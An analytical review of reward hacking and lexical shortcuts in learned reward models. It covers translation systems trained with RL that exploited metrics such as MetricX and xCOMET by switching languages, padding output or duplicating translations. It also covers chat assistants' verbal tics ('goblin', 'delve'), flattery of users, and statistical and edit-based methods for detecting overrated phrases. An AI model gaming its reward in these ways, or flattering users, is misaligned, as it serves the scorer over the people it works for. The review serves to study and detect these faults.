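| English to Chinese (another sentence) | paraphrase in English | −0.66 |
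| French to German | translation into Italian | −0.35 |
| French to German | paraphrase in French | −0.37 |
| French to German | German with added content | −0.29 |

On this scale, one minor error should count for 1 point, so the last four outputs have better scores than a translation with one minor error. xCOMET gave the Korean translation 97.9 out of 100 and the Chinese one with the invented clause 81.1. The examples show that the penalties were far too small. They do not show that each faulty output would have scored better than a correct one, because they do not include scores for correct translations by the same system.

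Liu and colleagues also say that systems trained on such metrics can repeat the source, and that a metric may give a copied source a perfect score. Most of the untranslated outputs they print paraphrase the source rather than copy it, and the English one that scored −0.66 adds details that are not in the source.

Neither the Korean output nor the added content is a lexical shortcut, because neither depends on a particular word appearing. The Korean output is a good translation in the wrong language, and MetricX cannot penalize the error because its input includes the source and the translation but not the language the user wanted. Added content differs because the metric has both texts and could in principle detect that one contains more than the other.

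Another failure more closely resembles the overuse of a fixed phrase. When the researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with only half a billion parameters on quality estimation alone, every output contained the translation twice. In the printed example, the words "Chinese translation:" separate the two copies. MetricX and xCOMET can score translations with or without a reference, and Liu and colleagues explain that the metric treats the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matches perfectly.

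Counting phrases in such outputs would show that "Chinese translation:" is suspiciously frequent. But the phrase would be a by-product, since the second copy probably earns the reward and the label only introduces it. The larger Qwen3 and LLaMAX3 models did not produce a second copy, although LLaMAX3 exploited the reward by switching languages instead.

Reinforcement learning amplifies all these faults in the same way that it amplifies an overrated phrase. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty applies to any feature of a text, including being in the wrong language. The odds of an output in the wrong language grew by a factor of about 147, or roughly $e^5$. With the KL weight that Liu and colleagues used, a bonus of only 5% of the standard deviation of a group's rewards would be enough to produce this increase at the optimum.

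This is only an illustration, because the shares are averages over many language pairs and training may have stopped well short of the optimum. Fluency is a likely source of such a bonus. The researchers chose language pairs that the model translated poorly, so a fluent sentence in a language it handled well could easily have scored higher than a clumsy one in the requested language.

### Rewarding each word with xCOMET

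Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, had more success with a design similar to the ellipsis experiment. Both rewarded every token according to whether it belonged to an error, but Ramos and colleagues took the errors from xCOMET instead of building their own scorer, and distinguished minor, major and critical errors. They also used far larger generators: NLLB, the 7-billion-parameter translation model Tower, and Gemma 2, a general language model with 9 billion parameters.

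They compared training on these token rewards with training on one xCOMET score per translation. On English to German texts from WMT 2024, Tower's xCOMET score was 88.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 91.9 after training on token rewards. BLEURT rose from 69.2 to 71.8, BLEU from 45.1 to 46.9 and chrF from 63.3 to 65.6. BLEU and chrF are not fitted to ratings, so shared training data can't explain their rise.

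Two professional translators also scored 200 translations by NLLB systems from 0 to 100. They gave the system with token rewards average scores of 66.9 and 56.1, about two points more than the fine-tuned system. They disagreed on whether token rewards or sentence rewards worked better. In a later comparison with Tower, which included longer texts, token rewards led by 2.3 points.

This is good evidence that token rewards from a published metric can improve translation, even though the reward still encourages extra words. A correct token gets 8 points, one in a minor error 4, in a major error 2, and in a critical error 1. Correcting a minor error in one token therefore adds 4 points, while inserting a harmless extra token adds 8. Ramos and colleagues say that clipping the updates reduces the advantage of longer translations. The rise in BLEU makes extreme padding unlikely, but they do not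 report output lengths, which would reveal milder padding.

With another set of weights, which gave 25 points to a correct token and 5, 1 and 0 to tokens in minor, major and critical errors, NLLB's English to French BLEU score fell from 45.6 to 41.5, and even its xCOMET score fell from 91.1 to 84.6. The researchers attribute these drops to the abrupt steps between reward levels. The large rewards for correct tokens could also have encouraged longer translations, and checking output lengths would help to decide between these explanations.

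Token rewards from xCOMET also lowered chrF by 6.5 to 7.5 points compared with fine-tuning on the two test sets of talks, although BLEU rose slightly. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training on token-level features reduced character-level accuracy. But on English to French, all five sets of weights they tried gave a chrF of about 60, including the set that lowered BLEU by four points. The drop seems at least as likely to come from a difference in how they calculated the scores as from a real change in the translations.

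This evaluation would almost certainly have detected a collapse like the hotel review, and probably a phrase that made most sentences absurd, as "conduct" did in some of the earlier outputs. A less conspicuous phrase could go undetected. Suppose training inserts an unnecessary phrase into 5% of the translations and a rater takes off 10 points each time. Among 200 translations, this affects ten and lowers the average score by half a point. A system that had improved in other ways could still come out two points ahead.

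Raters who score translations one at a time also have difficulty noticing repetition, because a phrase may be acceptable in each sentence and look suspicious only by the tenth. COMET and CometKiwi, two of the other metrics in the evaluation, belong to the same family as the reward model and may have the same biases.

The simplest evidence of overuse would be the frequency of each word and phrase in translations of the same source texts before and after training. Ramos and colleagues do not report such counts. Nor do He and colleagues, who tracked length and language, or Liu and colleagues, who sorted errors into broad types. Their results show that training can exploit published metrics, including with models of several billion parameters, but not whether any of these systems also came to overuse a particular word.

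## Overused words in chat assistants

Chat assistants learn from human preferences in much the same way as translation systems trained on learned metrics. OpenAI and a few linguists have counted overused words in the assistants' output, and their millions of users also notice repeated words.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT, and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. Users' examples in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) include "sensible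 little goblin" and a description of ovens as "filthy little goblins".

OpenAI did not find these figures alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, there was a larger increase, and this time it had a clear pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as any other response:

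$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

Part of this difference could come from the users. People who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more often about fantasy games, where goblins are common. The personality's system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every conversation, also included a request for "playful use of language".

Android Authority reported that mentions of "goblin" had apparently grown nearly 40-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The newsletter Learn AI Repeat gives the same growth, as a 3,881% increase, but only for the Nerdy personality, so the increase across all of ChatGPT may have been much smaller.

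### What the audit compared

OpenAI suspected that its models overused "goblin" and "gremlin" because of the training that taught them to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

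The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, but news sites have often misreported it. The Deep Feed (2026) wrote that the reward scored creature words "76.2% more favorably", which treats the figure as the size of the bonus. Particle.news' *OpenAI Blames Mis-Tuned Rewards for GPT 'Goblin' Habit, Adds GPT-5.5 Prompt Ban* reported it as a share of a single dataset. OpenAI published neither the size of the bonus nor the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16 of them. If the reward were equally likely to score the words higher or lower, and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would show higher scores about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same share would be even less likely to occur by chance.

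The larger uncertainty is whether the creature words themselves raised the scores. Gizmodo wrote that answers with creatures scored higher than "otherwise similar answers", but OpenAI had matched the answers only by task. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playful answers. OpenAI does not report adding the word to an answer, or removing it, and then rescoring the answer.

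Replacing "filthy little goblins" with "filthy little tyrants" would have kept the joke but removed the creature, so a lower score would have meant that the reward overrated the word "goblins". Replacing the phrase with "dirty" would have removed the joke too, and the designers would have intended a lower score in that case.

It is also unclear what kind of scorer produced the reward. Mother Jones wrote that human evaluators ranked the answers, but OpenAI did not say so in its account. A reward model fitted to ratings could have learned a lexical shortcut from them. If a language model instead graded answers against a description of the personality, the preference for goblins would have come from that model and not from rating data. Outsiders cannot check which scorer was used, because the outputs, the scores and the audit all belong to the company.

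### How the word spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked how often its model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with the prompt and without it, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The company concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to responses without the prompt.

We would expect equal proportional increases if training raised the log-odds of the word "goblin" by the same amount everywhere. Suppose the word appears in 0.5% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of other answers. If the odds quadruple in both, the shares become about 2% and 0.04%. The same network writes both kinds of answer, and training did not reward it for keeping the word out of the others. Most of ChatGPT's answers are not Nerdy ones, so the word appears many times even if only a tiny share of them contain it. Repeating the training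 without the Nerdy reward would have been a cleaner test, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

Overuse of the word could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. If the examples overuse "goblin", the next model learns to overuse it too, even without a reward favouring it at that stage. Its outputs may then become examples for later models.

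OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The released GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the overuse. The fine-tuning examples may explain the increase, but the faulty reward may also have remained in use during part of that training, and the published account does not separate the two effects.

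### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. The size of the fall is weak evidence about the model itself, because the earlier shares imply that mentions would have dropped by about two thirds if Nerdy users had started getting ordinary answers from a model with the same weights.

OpenAI then removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained the words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. In Codex, where employees had noticed the habit at once, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces this instruction, which forbids the model from mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons or any other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The instruction suppresses the words but doesn't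 remove the learned tendency. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without the instruction.

The account has no figures for a model trained after the reward and the data had both changed, so it does not show how well the repair worked. There is little later evidence. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews what researchers, developers and users had written up to 1 October 2026 and finds few comparable measurements for the newest models. Users of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had posted both complaints and praise, often without the full prompts and answers needed to check them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* is an anecdotal report of another possible tic, whose cause is unknown.

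### "Delve" and the scientific abstract

Complaints about "delve" predate those about goblins. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) looked for words that scientists had begun to use because chat assistants use them. They counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical research, and listed those that became more common between 2020 and 2024. They went through the steepest increases, excluding words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained words.

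They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in PubMed.

The procedure identifies words that ChatGPT overuses, but it doesn't show which stage of training caused the overuse. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) investigates this by comparing two versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The Base version was trained only to predict text. The Instruct version also went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

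Juzek and Ward gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to continue. Each version wrote more than two million words, and they compared how often each word occurred in the two sets of text.

"Nuanced" had the largest percentage increase, from 0.6 occurrences per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The reported increase of 8,343% for "nuanced" is imprecise, because a rate of 0.6 per million means that Base wrote the word only once or twice, and one occurrence more or less would have changed the percentage greatly. "Radar" was also on the list, because some of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct kept to the topic. But of the 814 words that were significantly more common in Instruct's continuations than in Base's, 813 were also more common than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

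### Do raters prefer the words?

If preference training causes the overuse, raters should tend to choose texts with these words. Juzek and Ward tested this twice.

In the first experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. They recruited 201 people in India and analysed 607 ratings of these pairs. In half of the pairs, "delve" appeared in the first sentence, and raters tended to reject those abstracts. They had no clear preference in the other pairs. The design put the words at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had to use terms like "surpasses" even where they didn't fit the content.

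The second experiment avoided forced wording. Llama Instruct used keywords to write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward scored each version by how much more often Instruct used its words than Base did. They then chose the 30 pairs of about equal length whose scores differed most. They left out every version containing any of the original 21 words, including "delve", because the public had become wary of them.

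The 400 participants came from countries where AI companies often hire raters, with 90% of the participants in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Each compared 20 pairs. Almost half failed the attention checks, read too fast or stopped early, which left 4,039 ratings.

| Experiment and pairs | Raters who chose the version with more of the words |
|---|---|
| 2024, "delve" in the first sentence | about 42% |
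| 2024, other pairs | about 52% |
| 2025, all pairs | 52.4% |
| 2025, pairs with "nuanced" | 46.6% |
| 2025, pairs without "nuanced" | 54.5% |

*The 2024 shares follow from the coefficients of Juzek and Ward's regression.*

Juzek and Ward report the 52.4% as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. They are not, because each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. A second analysis that allowed for this also gave 52.4%, with a standard error that works out at about 1.6 percentage points. Its very strong result (z = 33.2) comes from comparing the estimate with zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in eight, so the evidence for a general preference is weak.

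"Nuanced" makes the result harder to interpret. Its use increased most between Base and Instruct, but raters more often rejected the versions that contained it. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data. They suggest that the word had become conspicuous, as "delve" had. The raters who judged Llama's answers earlier might still have liked it, but an experiment with later raters can't confirm that.

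In principle, a small preference would be enough. Under the usual model of pairwise choices, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.1. The optimal policy would then multiply the odds of the favoured version by 2.6 with a KL weight of 0.1, and by about 15,000 with a weight of 0.01. "Nuanced" became 84 times as common, which is between those figures. The raters' preference is therefore not too small for this explanation to work, although the experiment measured the combined effect of many words, not the effect of any single word.

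### Rival explanations

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, is the easiest possible cause to test. Juzek and Ward found the 21 words to be far rarer in arXiv abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what text ChatGPT was trained on, but the Llama comparison doesn't depend on that. Llama Base had finished pretraining and still hardly ever wrote "nuanced", so pretraining alone can't have caused the overuse in Llama, although the model must have learned the word, and the kind of text it appears in, during pretraining.

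Supervised fine-tuning is a stronger alternative explanation. Juzek and Ward attribute the difference between Base and Instruct mainly to preference training, partly because no other stage was known to cause overuse of words. OpenAI's account, published a year later, weakens that argument by describing fine-tuning examples as a route by which "goblin" passed from one model to another. If Llama Instruct was fine-tuned on answers that overused "underscore", it could have started overusing the word before preference training.

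Several other studies do make preference training a plausible cause. In *BA-DPO* (2026), in every setting tested, models trained with DPO learned biases that annotators shared, including real biases related to length and formatting. The closest evidence on wording is in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which examines the construction "X rather than Y". Raters favoured answers with "rather than" in three of four preference datasets, most strongly in the two with human raters. In a comparison that the goblin audit lacks, four reward models all scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it, by more than the clause's length and tone would explain.

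A chat assistant can overuse a word even if the reward model gave that word no bonus. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that DPO changed which brands a model recommended, although the training data hardly mentioned them. In 260,000 pairs of answers, the brand that the model later picked appeared in only three of the better answers and one of the worse ones. Indirect associations must have caused most of the change. In the same way, raters who liked a formal, scholarly tone could have made "delve" more common without ever seeing it. A search of the rating data for "delve" would then find nothing suspicious.

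The identity of the raters might also matter. One popular theory is that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and that Nigerian raters rewarded it. Juzek and Ward found no sign that any national variety favours the 21 words. However, they used the International Corpus of English, which has only about a million words for most varieties. A word that occurs five times per million words would appear about five times in such a sample, so their search could easily miss a real difference.

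Another possible explanation is that raters work under time pressure. A rushed rater who skims two unfamiliar texts may take a scholarly word as a sign of quality, since noticing the word is quicker than checking the content. The same person might choose differently with more time. Repeating the experiment with and without a time limit, using raters from the same population, would help to separate the effect of time pressure from raters' preferences.

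People's taste in words also changes. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that words typical of ChatGPT became abruptly more common in unscripted podcasts after its release. In their experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot led participants to adopt its words. Raters who have used an assistant for years may come to like its vocabulary, or they may recognise it and rate it lower, as with "delve".

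### Shortcuts and preferences satisfied too often

A lexical shortcut rewards a phrase even when a single use is unwarranted, as with "united nations" in a translation about football. Some overused phrases are different because people do prefer the individual answers that contain them. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming". The phrase becomes a problem when it appears in answer after answer.

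Ratings of single answers or pairs don't capture this. Suppose that a phrase appears in a share $f$ of the answers that a user reads and that each occurrence is worth $a - cf$ to that user. It is worth $a$ when it is rare, and its value falls as it becomes common. The average benefit per answer is then

$$f\,(a - cf)$$

With $a = 1$ and $c = 2$, the user is happiest when a quarter of the answers contain the phrase ($f = 1/4$). At one half the benefit is gone, and if every answer contains the phrase, the user loses 1 point per answer. These invented numbers illustrate why an accurate reward model does not prevent overuse. Raters who rarely see the phrase give it about 1 point each time. A reward model that reproduces their judgements exactly also gives it 1 point, however often the generator already uses it, so training pushes $f$ well past one quarter.

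Flattery is the best-supported example of such a preference. Wu and colleagues describe three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, with 2,405 participants. Participants rated assistants higher and trusted them more when the assistants validated them, although the validation made participants less willing to repair conflicts with others. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, OpenAI updated GPT-6 on 29 October 2026 to make it less flattering, which should remove the "Excellent question!" that had opened almost every answer. Praising an excellent question is fine, but users learn nothing from the praise when every question gets it.

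Some phrases belong to both groups, preferences satisfied too often and words that were never wanted. "Goblin" may have begun in the first group, because the Nerdy prompt called for playfulness and goblins are playful. It was unwanted from the start in answers to users who had never chosen that personality. If the reward gave a goblin more points than an equally funny tyrant, there was also a shortcut within the Nerdy personality, but the published audit can't settle whether it did. Raters may have liked "delve" and related words, or used them as a quick sign of good writing, and the experiments so far don't distinguish the two. "Rather than" is mixed in a different way, because the reward models gave the most credit to clauses that annoyed at least one reader.

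The rate that counts as overuse also depends on the kind of text. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted emphatic corrections such as "This is not a course. It is a journey" in human texts and in texts by three sizes of the assistant Claude. In speeches, the models used the figure 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. The samples were small, and neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the seven genres tested. If the pattern is real, a fixed reward bonus for the figure can't be the whole explanation, because it would have raised the models' rate in both genres. Boggia blames preference training but calls this an inference, because he did not compare the models with versions that lacked it.

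Translation systems could develop either fault. "Conduct" was wrong in the sentences that Pang and colleagues printed, and a bilingual rater could have said so after reading one of them. But if a system always translated the German "allerdings" as "however", and never as "though" or "admittedly", raters might not object to any of its sentences. The overuse would show only in a comparison with how often human translators choose "however" for the same texts.

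## Detecting lexical shortcuts

A suspected word such as "however" is easy to count in a system's translations. Finding an overrated phrase that nobody suspects is harder. Showing that the reward model favors the phrase itself, and not just the good translations in which it appears, is harder still. Evidence can come from the rating data, the reward model's scores or the generator's output, and a phrase that looks suspicious in one of these may look harmless in another.

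### Counting labels in the rating data

The quickest check needs only the ratings. For each phrase, a researcher compares the share of good labels with the base rate, which is the share of good labels in the whole collection. Gardner and colleagues proposed a statistic for this in *Competency Problems*, a 2021 paper on accidental patterns in language data:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

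Here $n$ is the number of rated translations that contain the phrase, $\hat p$ is the share of them with a good label, and $p_0$ is the base rate. The denominator is how much $\hat p$ would typically vary by chance if the phrase were unrelated to the label.

In the invented collection of 10,000 translations, 40% were good overall, but so were all sixty that contained "united nations". This gives

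$$z = \frac{1 - 0.4}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/60}} \approx 9.5$$

A $z$ above 2 would be unusual for a single phrase chosen in advance. But a search covers thousands of phrases, and some will have high values by chance. For example, a phrase that occurs five times and happens to appear only in good translations has a $z$ of 2.7.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the accepted error rate by the number of phrases tested. With 10,000 phrases and an error rate of 5%, a result must have a probability below 0.000005, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 4.4. "United nations" easily meets this threshold. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than $0.05\,k/m$, where $k$ is its position in the list, and flags that phrase and every phrase before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged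 phrases should be false alarms.

The $z$-statistic is inaccurate for rare phrases, so an exact calculation is better. With a base rate of 40%, the probability of five good translations out of five is 1%, but the $z$-statistic of 2.7 gives 0.3%. At the same base rate, the test with the Bonferroni threshold can never flag a phrase that occurs 13 times or fewer, even if every translation containing it is good, although a reward model can still learn from 13 examples.

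Very common words have the opposite problem, because the statistic grows with the square root of $n$ and even a trivial deviation becomes significant in a huge collection. It therefore makes sense to require a minimum difference as well as a minimum $z$. In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, 98.3% of ellipses were free of errors, compared with a base rate of about 86.4%, but $z$ would reach 4.4 only if the annotators had seen about 160 ellipses.

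These calculations treat the ratings as independent, which they often aren't. If one strong system translated all sixty "united nations" texts, and they came from five documents, the evidence is closer to five observations than to sixty. A narrower base rate helps account for the system and the type of text. If 90% of that system's formal translations were good, sixty out of sixty gives a $z$ of only 2.6, so these two factors could explain most of the association. Even then, the reward model may use "united nations" as a substitute for knowing which system wrote the translation, because its input includes the words but no system label.

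Gardner and colleagues considered tasks in which no single word should reveal the label, so any word with a high $z$ is an artefact. In translation, legitimate cues such as untranslated words would also have an extreme $z$, so somebody still has to separate them from the artefacts.

### Predicting ratings without the source

Counting covers one phrase at a time. To measure how well the whole wording of a translation predicts its rating, a researcher can train a network on the same ratings but withhold the source and the reference. Perrella and colleagues did this in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2024), and also trained one network that receives only the source and another that receives only the reference. They called all three sentinel metrics. None of them can check whether a translation is accurate, so if one ranks highly, the ratings or the way researchers compare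 metrics may be flawed.

*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag et al.) reports how the sentinels performed in the 2024 WMT metrics competition. Each score averages a metric's agreement with human ratings of segments and of systems. The sentinel that was given only the translation scored 0.65. CometKiwi, which also uses the source, scored 0.64, and chrF, which compares the translation with a reference, scored 0.61. The best metrics reached about 0.72. The source-only sentinel scored 0.51, which is roughly the floor, because it gives all translations of one source the same score.

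Perrella and colleagues concluded that leading metrics may base their scores partly on spurious correlations in their training data. This agrees with what Sun and colleagues had found for older quality estimation models.

A translation-only sentinel can also score well for a legitimate reason, because weak systems tend both to write clumsy sentences and to get the meaning wrong, so clumsiness predicts mistranslation. An editor who knew no German could often guess which English translations were bad. The sentinel's score therefore shows how well a metric could do without checking the source, but not whether it would do so by judging fluency or by recognising favoured phrases.

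MQM annotations categorize each error, so a researcher could keep only the translations in which annotators found no fluency errors and test whether the sentinel still predicts the accuracy errors. If it does, it must be using cues other than obvious clumsiness, such as vocabulary, topic or patterns typical of a particular system. Deleting one phrase at a time from these translations would show which phrases the sentinel depends on.

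### Letting a language model propose the patterns

A list of words and phrases can't represent every surface pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) had GPT-4o read batches of 40 texts without their labels and suggest patterns. GPT-4o wrote each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text, and a second language model checked the code. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the code on all the data, tested each pattern's association with the labels on 70% of it, and repeated the test on the other 30%. They used an exact test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and required the odds of the label to be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it.

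They applied this search separately to each of the six parts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chat responses labeled as chosen or rejected according to human preferences.

| Part | Significant patterns | Example | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 195 | names of Harry Potter houses | chosen | 3.6 |
| Focus | 163 | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | apologetic words | chosen | 25.5 |
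| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | "renowned", "famous" and similar words | rejected | 1.6 |
| Precise_IF | 0 | | | |

*Results from Ravuru and Srivastava.*

The phrase in the Math part looks most like a lexical shortcut. Of the responses that contained it, 86% were chosen, and the odds ratio implies that only about 21% of the others were. Promising to solve a problem step by step does not make the solution correct. A model that often opens this way may have happened to solve more of the problems, much as a strong system translated all sixty "united nations" texts. Checking which models wrote these responses would show whether this is the explanation.

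Other patterns are probably legitimate. In the Safety part, responses that refused a request for personal information were always chosen, and refusing is often right. A Harry Potter house name may be the correct answer to a question about Harry Potter, although Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this pattern to noise in the annotations.

In the Precise_IF part, which tests whether responses follow exact instructions, none of the 95 proposed patterns was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that they can't tell whether the responses contain no such patterns or whether their code couldn't express them. Plausibly, none was significant because the right form of a response depends on the instruction, so no feature is good or bad in general. If so, a shortcut in this part would involve both the instruction and the response, and searching only the responses for phrases would miss it.

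Ravuru and Srivastava describe these results as recovering known biases of reward models, but they did not test a reward model on RewardBench 2, and no reward model in the study was trained on it. The table shows patterns in the benchmark's labels and can't show what a reward model has learned.

Their experiments with text classifiers show that a model does not always rely on the patterns in its training data. They found ten patterns in the training data for a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They had GPT-4o remove each pattern from a sample of texts without changing the correct answer. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa's on six, although both had trained on the same data. For film reviews, patterns of positive and negative words had average odds ratios of about 5, yet removing them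 had no significant effect in any of the 13 cases tested.

A strong association in the data is therefore poor evidence that a model depends on the phrase. Some of the negative results are also weak. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 failed the test on both classifiers, but the test had only 27 pairs of texts for it. Its average effect was 7.4 percentage points, more than twice the minimum the researchers required, so the test may have been too small to detect a real effect.

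UNMASK's experiments did not include translation. The method should work on MQM data, because a line of code can check the source and the translation together, but nobody has reported trying it.

### Changing the phrase and scoring again

To find out whether the reward model overrates a phrase, a researcher can change the phrase and nothing else. Let $y_i$ be a translation of source $x_i$, and let $y_i^{+w}$ be the same translation with the phrase $w$ inserted. The mean effect on the score over $n$ translations is

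$$\hat\Delta(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R(x_i, y_i^{+w}) - R(x_i, y_i)\big]$$

For sources that don't mention the United Nations, inserting "united nations" adds an error, so the score should fall. A rise would be clear evidence of a shortcut. A small fall is harder to interpret, because we don't know how far the score should have fallen. A neutral phrase $c$ provides the comparison:

$$\hat\Delta(w) - \hat\Delta(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R(x_i, y_i^{+w}) - R(x_i, y_i^{+c})\big]$$

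Suppose inserting "united nations" into 400 translations lowers the score by 0.3 points on average, while inserting "county councils" in the same places lowers it by 0.9. Translations with "united nations" then score 0.6 points higher on average than those with a similar phrase. If this difference has a standard deviation of 2 points across translations, the standard error of its average is $2/\sqrt{400} = 0.1$, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

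The neutral phrase should match the suspect phrase in length, grammar and frequency. Using several neutral phrases is safer, since the reward model could overrate or underrate any one of them. Comparing against a neutral phrase is also essential when the reward is a sum over tokens. With the scorer that Pang and colleagues built, inserting almost anything raises the reward, and only this comparison isolates the part of the increase due to the ellipsis.

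A reward model that penalizes awkward sentences may score "county councils" and "united nations" differently in a sentence about football because one fits slightly better than the other. To control for this, a researcher can measure the probability of each edited sentence under a separate language model and compare only pairs with similar probabilities. The score may also depend on where the phrase appears in the sentence, so both phrases should be tested in every position used.

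The measured effect of adding a phrase depends on the quality of the original translations. In the invented classifier, adding "united nations" to gibberish raised the chance the classifier gave it of being good by 47 percentage points. A translation already given a 95% chance could gain at most 5 points. A test that used only good translations would therefore miss most of the effect, so the sample should include poor translations, including some of the generator's own failures.

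Deleting a phrase can also delete meaning. If the source mentions the United Nations, deleting "united nations" from the translation should lower the score, and a reward model that didn't lower it would be failing to penalise an omission. Replacement avoids this problem for phrases with close synonyms. If "conduct an investigation" scores much higher than "carry out an investigation" for the same sources, the meaning can't account for the difference.

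All of these tests require the tester to already suspect a particular word or phrase. They also create sentences that no translator would write, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. An effect found only in such sentences may not matter until the generator starts to produce similar ones.

### Finding suspects by explaining scores

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose suspects for the insertion test. It receives a user's prompt and two chat responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and describes features that might explain the difference. Another language model then edits both responses. It adds the feature $m$ to the lower-scoring response $y^L$ and removes it from the higher-scoring response $y^H$, and the reward model scores the edited versions:

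$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = r(y^L_{+m}) - r(y^L), \qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}} = r(y^H_{-m}) - r(y^H)$$

An explanation passes both tests if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. He et al. used these outcomes to train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed.

They tested the explainer on 300 new pairs of responses, with three explanations for each. For a reward model called FsfairX, 65% of the best explainer's explanations passed the adding test, 59% passed the removal test, and 48% passed both, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without this training. The tests are lenient, because any change in the right direction counts as a pass. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests.

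The edits printed in the paper show how hard it is to change only one feature of a response. One edit was meant to state where the information comes from. It changed "FM system", which scored −1.82, to "According to the statement, FM systems.", which scored −0.62, but it also made the noun plural and added a full stop. Another edit was meant to put the answer before the context. The original response to "Why can cattle fly?" wrongly implied that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the front raised the score from 0.30 to 3.03, but it also supplied a clear correct answer that the response had lacked.

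He and colleagues checked the quality of the edits by having two language models rate them from 1 to 10. The edits received average scores between 9.2 and 9.6, while random edits scored between 1.8 and 4.2. These ratings can confirm that most edits are small, but a small edit can still change something that affects the reward model's score.

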